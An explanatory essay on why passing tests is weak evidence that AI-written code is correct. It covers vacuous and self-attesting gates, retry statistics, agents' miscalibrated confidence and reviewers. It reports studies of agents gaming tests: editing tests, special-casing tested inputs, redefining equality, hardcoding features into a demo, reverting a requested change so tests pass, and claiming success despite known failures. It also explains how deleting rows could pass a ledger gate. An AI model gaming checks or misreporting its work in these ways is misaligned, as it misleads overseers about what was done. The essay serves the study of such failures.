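Ten of the 14 false accepts occurred because the gate required every item in a collection to meet a condition, and the collection was empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this defect vacuity, a term from formal verification. In their clearest example, a gate for an unbalanced ledger checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

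A gate can also create the empty collection itself. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched the document for citations to law reports on a known list and checked each one it found. The search missed an invented case cited to a report that was not on the list, so the gate passed the document.

The fix is to check first that the items exist. The repaired ledger gate records the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing. The same defect occurs in ordinary test suites. Bhardwaj and colleagues found it in 14 of their own tests, including three security tests that still passed when the software had no tools left to check.

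Another kind of defect, which they call self-attestation, occurs when a check relies on an answer supplied by the thing it is checking. One rule required every passing verdict to include a non-blank explanation. The code tested this by calling a function that belonged to the explanation itself, so a blank explanation with an altered function could pass. In another case, an installer test used a stand-in system that always reported success, although many real systems refuse that kind of installation. A gate would have the same defect if it accepted an agent's report of its test results instead of running the tests itself.

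Requiring the explanation to exist would not help, because it already does. The check has to get its answer from something that the worker, or whatever else is being checked, cannot control. The damaged files could not expose self-attestation, because that defect is in the code that reads the files. Two AI agents that had not written the code found three examples of this defect during an audit.

### What a used set of faults can still measure

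Once a set of faults has guided repairs, a perfect score on it shows that the repairs worked on those faults, but no longer estimates how many other faults would go undetected. The same limit applies to MuTAP's 93.57% and to any loop that ends with no surviving mutants, because in both cases the model wrote its tests after seeing the mutants. The set can still catch old defects that return, and Bhardwaj and colleagues keep their 47 gate defects as regression tests for this reason.

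A test suite's quality has to be measured on faults that the loop didn't use, and by that measure the loops do improve the tests. On a sample of 50 real bugs, AdverTest's first tests found 26%, and those from the full loop found 54%. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran MuTAP's tests on 1,710 faulty programs written by people and detected up to 468 more of them than comparable methods did. Neither result shows that a suite with no surviving mutants would find nearly all real bugs.

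A new set of faults is easy to make, but it too stops measuring quality once its results guide repairs. In their next release, Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed the three gates that had accepted bare headings. The 23.3% therefore describes the old gates, and measuring the new ones properly would require a third kind of fault.

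## Why does a pass mean less when the generator can keep trying?

A test suite loses its value as a measure of code when the generator keeps repairing the code until the tests pass. Planted faults likewise lose their value as a measure of a test suite once they have been used to repair it. Retries make a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct even if the generator learns nothing from its failures and starts again each time.

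### Independent retries against a fixed suite

Suppose a generator writes a new program on every attempt, and the same test suite checks each one. Let c be the share of attempts that are correct and f the chance that a wrong one passes. If correct programs always pass, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

If 20% of attempts are correct (c = 20%) and 5% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 5%), then 1,000 attempts produce 200 correct programs, which all pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 40 pass. So 83% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder task with the same f, where only 2% of attempts are correct, 20 correct programs and 49 wrong ones pass, so only 29% of the accepted programs are correct.

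Further attempts don't change the chance that a passing program is correct. On the harder task, a single attempt passes 6.9% of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts passes 97% of the time, but a program that passes still has only a 29% chance of being correct. Counting all the tests corrects for repeated random batches, but it doesn't help here because the tests stay the same while the program changes.

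When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more attempts lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose c, the chance that an attempt is correct, is 20% for half the tasks and 2% for the other half. With one attempt per task, 71% of accepted programs are correct. This falls to 64% with up to ten attempts and 56% with no limit. The easier tasks tend to pass early, so later passes come mostly from the harder tasks, where most passes are false accepts. A program that first passes on the twentieth attempt is correct only about 33% of the time. The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence of whether the code is correct, but a log of the final test run omits it.

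### Why ten attempts can be too many

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short Python problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem, and the tests from the HumanEval benchmark served as the tester. To find the false accepts, they ran the passing programs through HumanEval+, which has the same problems and many more tests. One false accept was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned fractions into whole numbers. HumanEval's tests for that problem used only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

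No number of retries can raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model's first attempts are correct more often than that, the weaker model can never match it by retrying. Several of the weaker models had limits below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

The weaker models also had more false accepts among their passing programs. Stroebl and colleagues suspected that these models understood the problems less well and wrote more fragile code. The formula predicts part of this pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass, because a lower c means a higher share of false accepts. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

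They then gave a correct program 1 point, subtracted a fixed penalty for a false accept, and gave 0 to a task with no passing program. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the calculation deducted nothing for extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks shows why the best limit can be so low. With a penalty of 2 points, accepting a program gains points on average only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. Programs that pass on the first, second and third attempts are correct 71%, 69% and 67% of the time, but those that pass on the fourth are correct only 65% of the time. The generator should therefore give up after three failures. With a penalty of 4 points, the chance must be above 80%, which even programs that pass on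 the first attempt don't reach, so the generator shouldn't try at all.

The best limit varied a lot between models when the penalty was low. The share of false accepts rose steeply with more attempts for one version of Llama 3.1 but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. All these models are much weaker than current ones, but the formula still applies to a current model on any task it rarely gets right.

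### Choosing a stricter pass mark

Real testers sometimes reject correct programs. If correct programs pass with probability t, the odds that an accepted program is correct are

(c / (1 − c)) × (t / f)

The first factor depends on the generator and the second on the tester. Some testers, such as a model that rates code, give a score, and the user chooses the pass mark. A higher mark lowers both t and f. A graph of t against f for every possible mark is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The ratio t/f is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for the chosen mark.

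A strict pass mark suits a loop that can easily retry, because rejecting a correct program only leads to more attempts. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct, and a stricter mark passes half of the correct programs and 1% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these pass rates, t/f, rises from 20 to 50, and the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 29% to 51%. The average wait for a pass rises from about 14 attempts to about 50.

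If some wrong programs get the tester's highest scores, raising the pass mark can't remove them without removing every other program too. Each extra attempt is then another chance to produce one of these wrong programs.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a related problem when small models solved mathematics questions and trained scoring models chose which partial solutions to continue. The scoring helped when the search produced one solution per question, but when it produced 32, the search solved fewer questions than 32 independent attempts with no scoring. A question counted as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right. In about 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and question set, the scoring model had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Discarding partial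 solutions differs from accepting finished code, but here too the tester's errors did more damage as the number of candidates grew.

### When failure messages guide the next attempt

Coding agents typically read the failure message, change the code and run the tests again rather than start from scratch. This usually raises c, which is why people build such loops. It can also raise f, because each message reveals something about the tests.

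In an extreme case, a suite has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the program is just a list of 100 guesses. After each attempt, the generator learns how many were right. It changes one guess at a time and keeps the change if the total goes up. After at most 101 attempts, the program scores 100 out of 100, although it would still get only half of any new questions right. If the generator learned only whether the program had passed the whole suite, it would have to guess all 100 answers at once.

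Statisticians have the same problem when they reuse held-out data. An analyst sets some data aside to check a model, revises the model after seeing the result, and checks it on the same data again. After enough rounds, the model fits chance patterns in that data. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a filter that lets analysts reuse held-out data many more times. It reports the held-out result, with random noise added, only when that result differs noticeably from the training result.

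A generate-and-test loop can use fresh tests in each round, limit the feedback, or hold back a final set of tests to use once. Regehr's compiler experiment used new YARPGen programs as tests during the repairs and kept Csmith for the end. Fresh tests take little effort when software can generate them and check the answers, but a lot when a person has to write them.

A fixed test suite can stay useful through many submissions if the generator gets little feedback. Suppose the suite has 300 random tests that the generator has never seen, and the generator learns only whether all of them passed. A program with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If the loop allows k submissions, the chance that it accepts a program at least that bad is at most k(1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this bound to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1% for one submission, 1.8% for ten and 3.2% for a thousand.

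The bound worsens slowly because each rejection shows the generator only that something failed. The calculation no longer holds if the tester names the failed tests, since the next program can then depend on what is in the suite.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what agents do when they are told which tests failed. GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The instructions asked for a reusable library that other developers could build into their own applications. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demo application. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests at any time and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code.

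The six runs without access to the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

However, in seven of those 12 runs, at least one of four main features, such as sorting or column resizing, worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo. The library's version was missing or unused. One of these runs passed 221 tests but contained no library. To confirm the finding, Ma and colleagues disabled the library code for column resizing in two deliveries that had passed every test. In one, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed. In the other, all 29 still passed because the demo never used that code.

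The tests were accurate, and the feedback improved the behaviour they checked. But a test that covers only the demo can't show whether another developer could reuse the table. Under one version of the instructions, the agents were to treat the tests as a development aid, not as the goal. All three Claude runs with that wording produced working libraries, but both GPT runs that used the tests left most of the library unused. The study shows that this happens, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often.

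### Tests that no correct program can pass

A correct library would have passed every test in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks on which a correct program had to fail. They took problems from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and either changed one expected answer so that it contradicted the specification or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the instructions.

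On SWE-bench, where tasks are repairs to real projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a changed answer. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the tested input, gave different answers depending on how often it had been called, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

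Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the contradictory versions, which can't be solved honestly. Retries may still do more good than harm, because most real tasks can be solved honestly.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
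- Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and prevented edits, but models could still write special cases for the tested inputs.
- Letting the model stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but changes in wording had a smaller effect on SWE-bench.

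The models date from 2025, and the researchers had rigged every task, so the results don't show how often agents fit code to tests in normal work. More recent evidence comes from tasks that an agent could complete honestly. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could check their work on a few visible cases, and the researchers then ran the resulting agents on held-out cases.

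Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs that tried to improve an existing agent and in 13 of the 33 that added new features to one. In one improvement task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that used keywords to recognise the categories of the visible cases. Its score rose by 59.4 points on those cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones. The run counts can't be compared directly with the ImpossibleBench rates, because a programmer can write overly narrow rules without intending to cheat.

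### How far visible scores exceed stricter ones

Several evaluations from late 2026 report both a looser and a stricter measure of the same work. AgentSWE compares results on visible cases with results on held-out ones. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) compares the share of tests passed with the share of assignments completed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents chains of 20 requests and checks the code after every step and at the end.

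| Evaluation | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSWE, the 11 best-looking new agents | At least 90 out of 100 on visible cases | 9.9 on average on held-out cases |
| AgentSWE, improvements to existing agents | 13.1 points gained on visible cases | 1.8 points gained on held-out cases |
| SWE-CoWork, two best models | About 63% of tests passed | Under 8% of assignments completed |
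| BOBA, GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% of chains correct at the end | 36.1% correct at every step |

The 11 runs in the first row come from 50 in which a coding agent built a new agent from scratch. The average held-out score for all 50 was 11.2, so a visible score above 90 did not indicate a better product. Fitting to the visible cases only partly explains the low held-out scores. Each task had just two visible cases, and the held-out cases were designed to cover requirements that those two left out. In 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers traced, the new agent also failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time.

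The second row is a cleaner measure of fitting because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. Some of the gap would still appear if the coding agent did no fitting, because the procedure kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

SWE-CoWork measures a different gap, because all its tests were private. Agents worked in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and had to find out what to build by asking them and searching the company's records. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7 of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra completed 8.

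Much of that drop could arise because an assignment is complete only when every requirement is met. If an assignment had six independent requirements and the agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete only 6% of its assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start raised its share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points but did not increase the number of assignments it completed. A loop that stops when most tests pass may therefore almost never complete an assignment.

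In BOBA, the right measure depends on how people use the code. In 42 of the 280 chains, GPT-6 Astra missed a request or broke something that had worked, but fixed the problem before the end. These faults would affect someone who puts each version into use, but not someone who receives only the final one.

Other evaluations measure whether an experienced developer would accept the work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at agents' code changes that had passed all the human-written tests. It estimated that these changes still needed 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept them, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. METR called these estimates very rough.

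*sudo L7* (2026) judges agents by the standards of a senior engineer, and even the strongest agents pass only about half their attempts. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria concern something other than whether the code works, so an agent can fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating one result.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code changes against criteria written by the maintainers of open-source projects, and a change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. When the benchmark was released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The new version also has larger tasks, so stricter grading isn't the only reason for the lower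 scores.

### Better tests and stronger generators

A program that passes is more likely to be correct when wrong programs are less likely to pass, or when the generator writes fewer wrong programs. The table gives the share of accepted programs that are correct, calculated with the formula for independent retries.

| Share of attempts that are correct | 5% of wrong programs pass | 1% of wrong programs pass |
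|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Benchmark designers have worked on improving the tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that each took open-source developers more than 40 hours to build, graded by a combination of unit tests, written scoring criteria and new types of verifiers. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), professional engineers designed, built and verified every task. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) scores each change on public and private tests, so readers can see any gap between the two scores.

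Adding visible tests isn't always enough. In AgentSWE, going from no visible cases to two raised the average held-out score by about 30 points on each of two tasks. Going from two to four made no difference on one task and lowered the score from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other, although each average comes from only three runs.

Stronger generators' scores also seem to fall less when the standard rises. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 9 points between the two versions of FrontierCode, while Kimi K3's, which started lower, fell by more than 26.

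On some tasks the gap is already small. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents passed an average of 90.9% to 98.2% of the hidden tests, depending on the set-up. The lowest average was mostly due to one agent, which applied a requirement from a project's rules file to code that the task had not mentioned. That code failed the hidden tests because they were based on the author's narrower reading of the task. A stricter score can therefore also reflect disagreements about what the task required.

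Harder tasks need stricter tests. For 95% of accepted programs to be correct, a test suite can pass at most 1.3% of wrong programs if the generator succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and at most about 0.1% if it succeeds on only 2%. A suite good enough for routine work may therefore be far too weak for the hardest tasks, which are also the ones where the generator retries most.

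## Can a coding agent judge its own work?

Most requests to a coding agent come without strict tests written in advance. The agent writes its own tests, runs them and, when they pass, reports that the work is finished, so it generates the code, tests it and decides when to stop. An overseer who accepts that report relies on the agent's tests and its stated confidence, both of which are weak evidence about the faults that remain.

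### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off every third item in an order. An agent misreads this as 10% off any order of three or more items. For three $10 items, its code charges $27 and its test expects $27, but the correct price is $29. A second test, with two $10 items, expects $20, which is correct under either reading. Both tests pass, and more tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

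The agent may have misread the request twice, once when writing the code and again when writing the test. Or it may have copied the test's expected price from the code it had just written, much as Zhao and colleagues saw a model do with a faulty Java method. Copying is much easier to prevent than repeated misreading.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much the copying reduces fault detection. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten programs for every task in three sets of short Python problems. For each task, the researchers chose the hardest fault among the programs that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the reference tests. They then asked the same model to write tests. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

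The model's tests detected about 25% of the faults when it was given only the task description, but about 14% when it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code. Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests afterwards, didn't close the gap either. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults.

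Tests written from the description alone detected more faults because they more often expected the right answer when they reached the faulty behaviour. Coverage didn't explain the difference, since in many cases these tests reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others did.

An agent can therefore easily improve its tests by writing them before the code, or in a new session that hasn't seen the code. But even those tests missed three-quarters of the faults in this study, though it used small models and deliberately hard faults. Tests written from a description can also reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, four models wrote test suites from descriptions of changes to real projects. Only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model, passed on the developers' own correct version. An agent that keeps changing its code until such a suite passes may break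 correct code.

### Different authors, same failures

An agent can misread the request again in a new session. To catch that error, the tests or a second program would have to come from an author who makes different mistakes. Engineers hoped that separate teams of people would do so, but the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment often failed on the same inputs.

Students at two universities wrote the programs, each working alone from the same specification. The programs decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. In the main experiment, which used a million inputs, six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. Eight programs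 failed on two of the inputs.

Several of the students had independently compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. People who work separately can still choose the same faulty shortcut.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

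BOBA, which gives agents chains of 20 requests, found a similar pattern in code. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. This overstates how often they made the same mistake, because two models can fail a hard request in different ways. Faulty hidden tests may also have caused some of the failures. A model that re-ran disputed cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to the tests, usually because they required something the request didn't state.

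A second model can still help. One of Otterson's critic models killed mutants that the other missed. But if two models each miss 10% of faults, together they may miss more than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

### When every candidate gives the same answer

An agent can also write several programs and compare their outputs, as compiler testers do with GCC and LLVM. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to programming-contest problems that come with a few public tests. A solver model writes candidate programs. An attacker, built on the same model, reads the candidates that have passed so far and looks for inputs on which they disagree. When it finds one, the model rereads the problem and decides which output is right. That input and output become a test for every later candidate.

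The attacker earns its reward only when outputs differ, so the method misses a wrong answer that every candidate shares, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Differential testing of compilers has the same limitation. If all ten candidates charged $27 for three items in the shop example, the comparison would not flag the error.

Even when the candidates do disagree, the majority is often wrong. On one set of problems, 38% of the new tests were valid when a majority vote supplied the expected answers, compared with 80% when the model supplied them by reading the problem. On the other set, the system solved 43.7% of the problems with voting and 49.7% with the model deciding. A similar search with no attacker solved 43.4%, so the tests based on voting barely improved the results.

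The attacker's tests rejected 165 of 291 wrong candidates that had passed the public tests, but also about 16% of the correct ones. That is a useful reduction in false accepts, but contest problems state their requirements much more precisely than most people do when they ask an agent for a change, so shared misreadings are probably more common in ordinary work.

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA also shows what happens when agents have only their own tests to rely on. It has 280 chains of requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent builds on the code it left after the previous request. The agent never learns the results of the hidden tests.

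The ten agents in the study completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of the chains. A large drop is expected, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of requests, independently each time, gets through 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. The agents got through without a failure in 39% of their attempts, and in other chains they repaired their mistakes before the end.

An undetected mistake makes later work more likely to fail. When earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on their own code nearly as well as on the developers' code, with an average gap of one percentage point. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed 18 points more often on average. Part of the increase was because hard requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' code. Most mistakes also lasted. Only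 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a clean run of the agent's tests. A clean run was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the work was right.

The agent's tests may still have exposed many faults while it was working, and the figures don't count faults that it repaired before submitting. But once the agent has repaired everything its tests detect, they can't detect most of the faults that remain.

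Sometimes an agent introduces a fault by trying to make all the tests pass. In one chain, Claude Fable 5 had correctly changed how a library wrote names, but two of the project's old tests still expected the previous format, which had an extra colon. While working on a later request that had nothing to do with names, Fable 5 found the two failures, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. This undid what two earlier requests had asked for. The other nine models passed the later request at the first attempt.

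### Reviewing finished code

An agent might notice more if it reviewed the code afresh. BOBA gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The models could write tests and run the code, but didn't know who had written it.

The models were right about whether code was correct 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 45% to 60% of the wrong code, but also 41% to 58% of the correct code.

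As with any tester, a reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that code is correct by t/f, where t is the share of correct code it accepts and f is the share of wrong code it accepts. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, accepted 92.2% of the correct code and 77.0% of the wrong code, a ratio of about 1.2. If it did equally well on ordinary submissions, of which 91.4% are correct, its approval would raise the chance that a submission is correct to only 92.7%.

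The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other authors' wrong code. They also rejected far more of the other authors' correct code. So a reviewer from another model family was stricter in these cases, but hardly better at telling correct code from wrong code.

The test was hard because the wrong code had already passed its author's own checks, and the pairing meant that reviewers couldn't do well just by recognising difficult requests. They also couldn't have found a fault that existed only because a hidden test went beyond the request. Still, an agent most needs a second opinion on code that has passed its own checks. The reviewers' own tests ran in 94% to 98% of the reviews, and restricting the results to those reviews changed the rates by at most two points.

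### One message from outside

When agents do learn that something is wrong, they can often act on it. In another experiment, when any request but the last in a chain failed, BOBA told the agent that verification had failed, without saying how, and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3. In a related experiment, once a mistake was repaired, it no longer made the next request more likely to fail.

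With the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because each repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to work out again what the code was for.

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when it didn't. After four rounds of messages that didn't name the tests, it had repaired only 28.8%. Some of the advantage of naming the tests may come from code fitted to them, since the same tests decided whether a repair had worked.

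These gains depend on the message being nearly always right, which it was because it came from the hidden tests. The researchers also tried false alarms on 100 of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69 without any messages, 76 with accurate ones, and 67 when it also received the message after half of its correct submissions. The strict reviewers rejected about half of the correct code, so letting one of them decide when to send the message might bring no benefit.

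### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can state a probability that its work is right instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An overseer could then spend more time on the doubtful cases. The probability needs two separate qualities.

An agent is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. To calculate the calibration error, researchers group tasks with similar estimates, compare the average estimate in each group with the share that succeeded, and average the gaps. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

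Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between successes and failures, and vice versa. If 35% of tasks succeed and the agent assigns every task a 35% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can't use its estimates to choose which tasks to check. If it instead assigns 95% to every success and 90% to every failure, it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident.

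### How confident agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. One agent did each task. A second agent, running the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs before giving its final estimate.

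| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they got. Their estimates also barely separated successes from failures. That separation, measured by AUROC, was slightly better before the work than after it for every model, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the model's confidence. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and flagged a specific setting that the change would need.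 Its estimate rose to 82% after it saw code that looked reasonable, but the code failed.

Claude's estimates during the work show why an average can mislead. Its average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, so it must have matched the true success rate of 27% at some point between the last two. But the estimates for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed stayed within five points of each other throughout, so Claude's growing doubt was almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail.

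Asking three models was no safer than asking one. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the benchmark. BOBA notes that OpenAI has found defects in roughly 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks, so some of the changes that failed may have been correct. Even if every defect had caused a correct change to fail, that would account for only about 30 of the 34 to 55 points of overconfidence measured after the work. The estimating agents also couldn't run tests, which a working agent normally can.

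These three models are about a year old. BOBA covers newer ones, but it doesn't include probability estimates from the agents. It samples 60 failed and 60 successful requests from each of five models and records whether the agent claimed success at the end. GPT-6 Astra did so in 98% of its failures and 97% of its successes. Claude Fable 5 did so in 65% of its failures but only 27% of its successes, so in this small sample its claim of success was evidence of failure. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and the agent submitted the work anyway.

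So a newer model's claim to have finished is not much better evidence than an older model's. These results don't show whether newer models would give better probabilities if asked.

### Looking for bugs first

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimated chance of success by 12 to 15 percentage points for all three models Kaddour and colleagues tested, sometimes for good reason. On one task, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that added a field to a search, but the change failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs had given it 25%, because it saw that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

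For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates almost equally on successful tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). This improved calibration, because the estimates had been too high, but it did not improve discrimination between successes and failures. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failures would make the estimates more informative, but neither difference was statistically significant.

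### Recalibration on past outcomes

An overseer can correct an agent's general overconfidence without a search for bugs. If 35% of past tasks succeeded when the agent estimated a 73% chance of success, the overseer can read 73% as 35%. Platt scaling does this for the whole range of estimates by fitting a smooth curve from past estimates to past outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search for bugs reduced it only to 0.30.

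Recalibration leaves the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. With so little discrimination, most of the corrected estimates will lie near 35%, and the overseer learns the agent's average success rate but little about the task at hand. The correction also goes out of date. A curve fitted when 35% of tasks succeed will be far too optimistic if the agent moves to tasks where it succeeds 2% of the time.

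A single confidence rating may also mix two kinds of doubt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate separately how confident they were in their next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed. The agents asked the user for details when the second rating passed a threshold. In simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, a combined score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence rating.

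Those weren't coding tasks, but the distinction applies to the shop example. The agent could be rightly confident that its code takes 10% off orders of three or more items, even if it has misread the rule. Asking about the rule would reveal the mistake, but the agent will only ask if it notices that the rule could mean something else.

### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activity may contain information about its success that the model doesn't put into words. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They recorded the final layer's state each time the agent chose an action, averaged these states over the whole task and reduced the result to 64 numbers. They then trained the probe on tasks with known outcomes to predict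 success from these numbers.

They tried three open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. On tasks it hadn't seen, the probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for estimates based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The probe discriminated far better than Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were much shorter, with at most ten turns, and the models had only 6.7 to 14 billion parameters.

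A probe could also do well partly by recognising which tasks are easy. That would help an overseer decide which tasks to delegate, but not which of two attempts at the same task is right. BOBA used matched pairs to test reviewers on that harder judgement, and the reviewers scored close to chance. Matsnev also points out that commercial interfaces don't expose a model's internal states, so only the developer can use a probe on a closed model.

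### Rewarding honest probabilities

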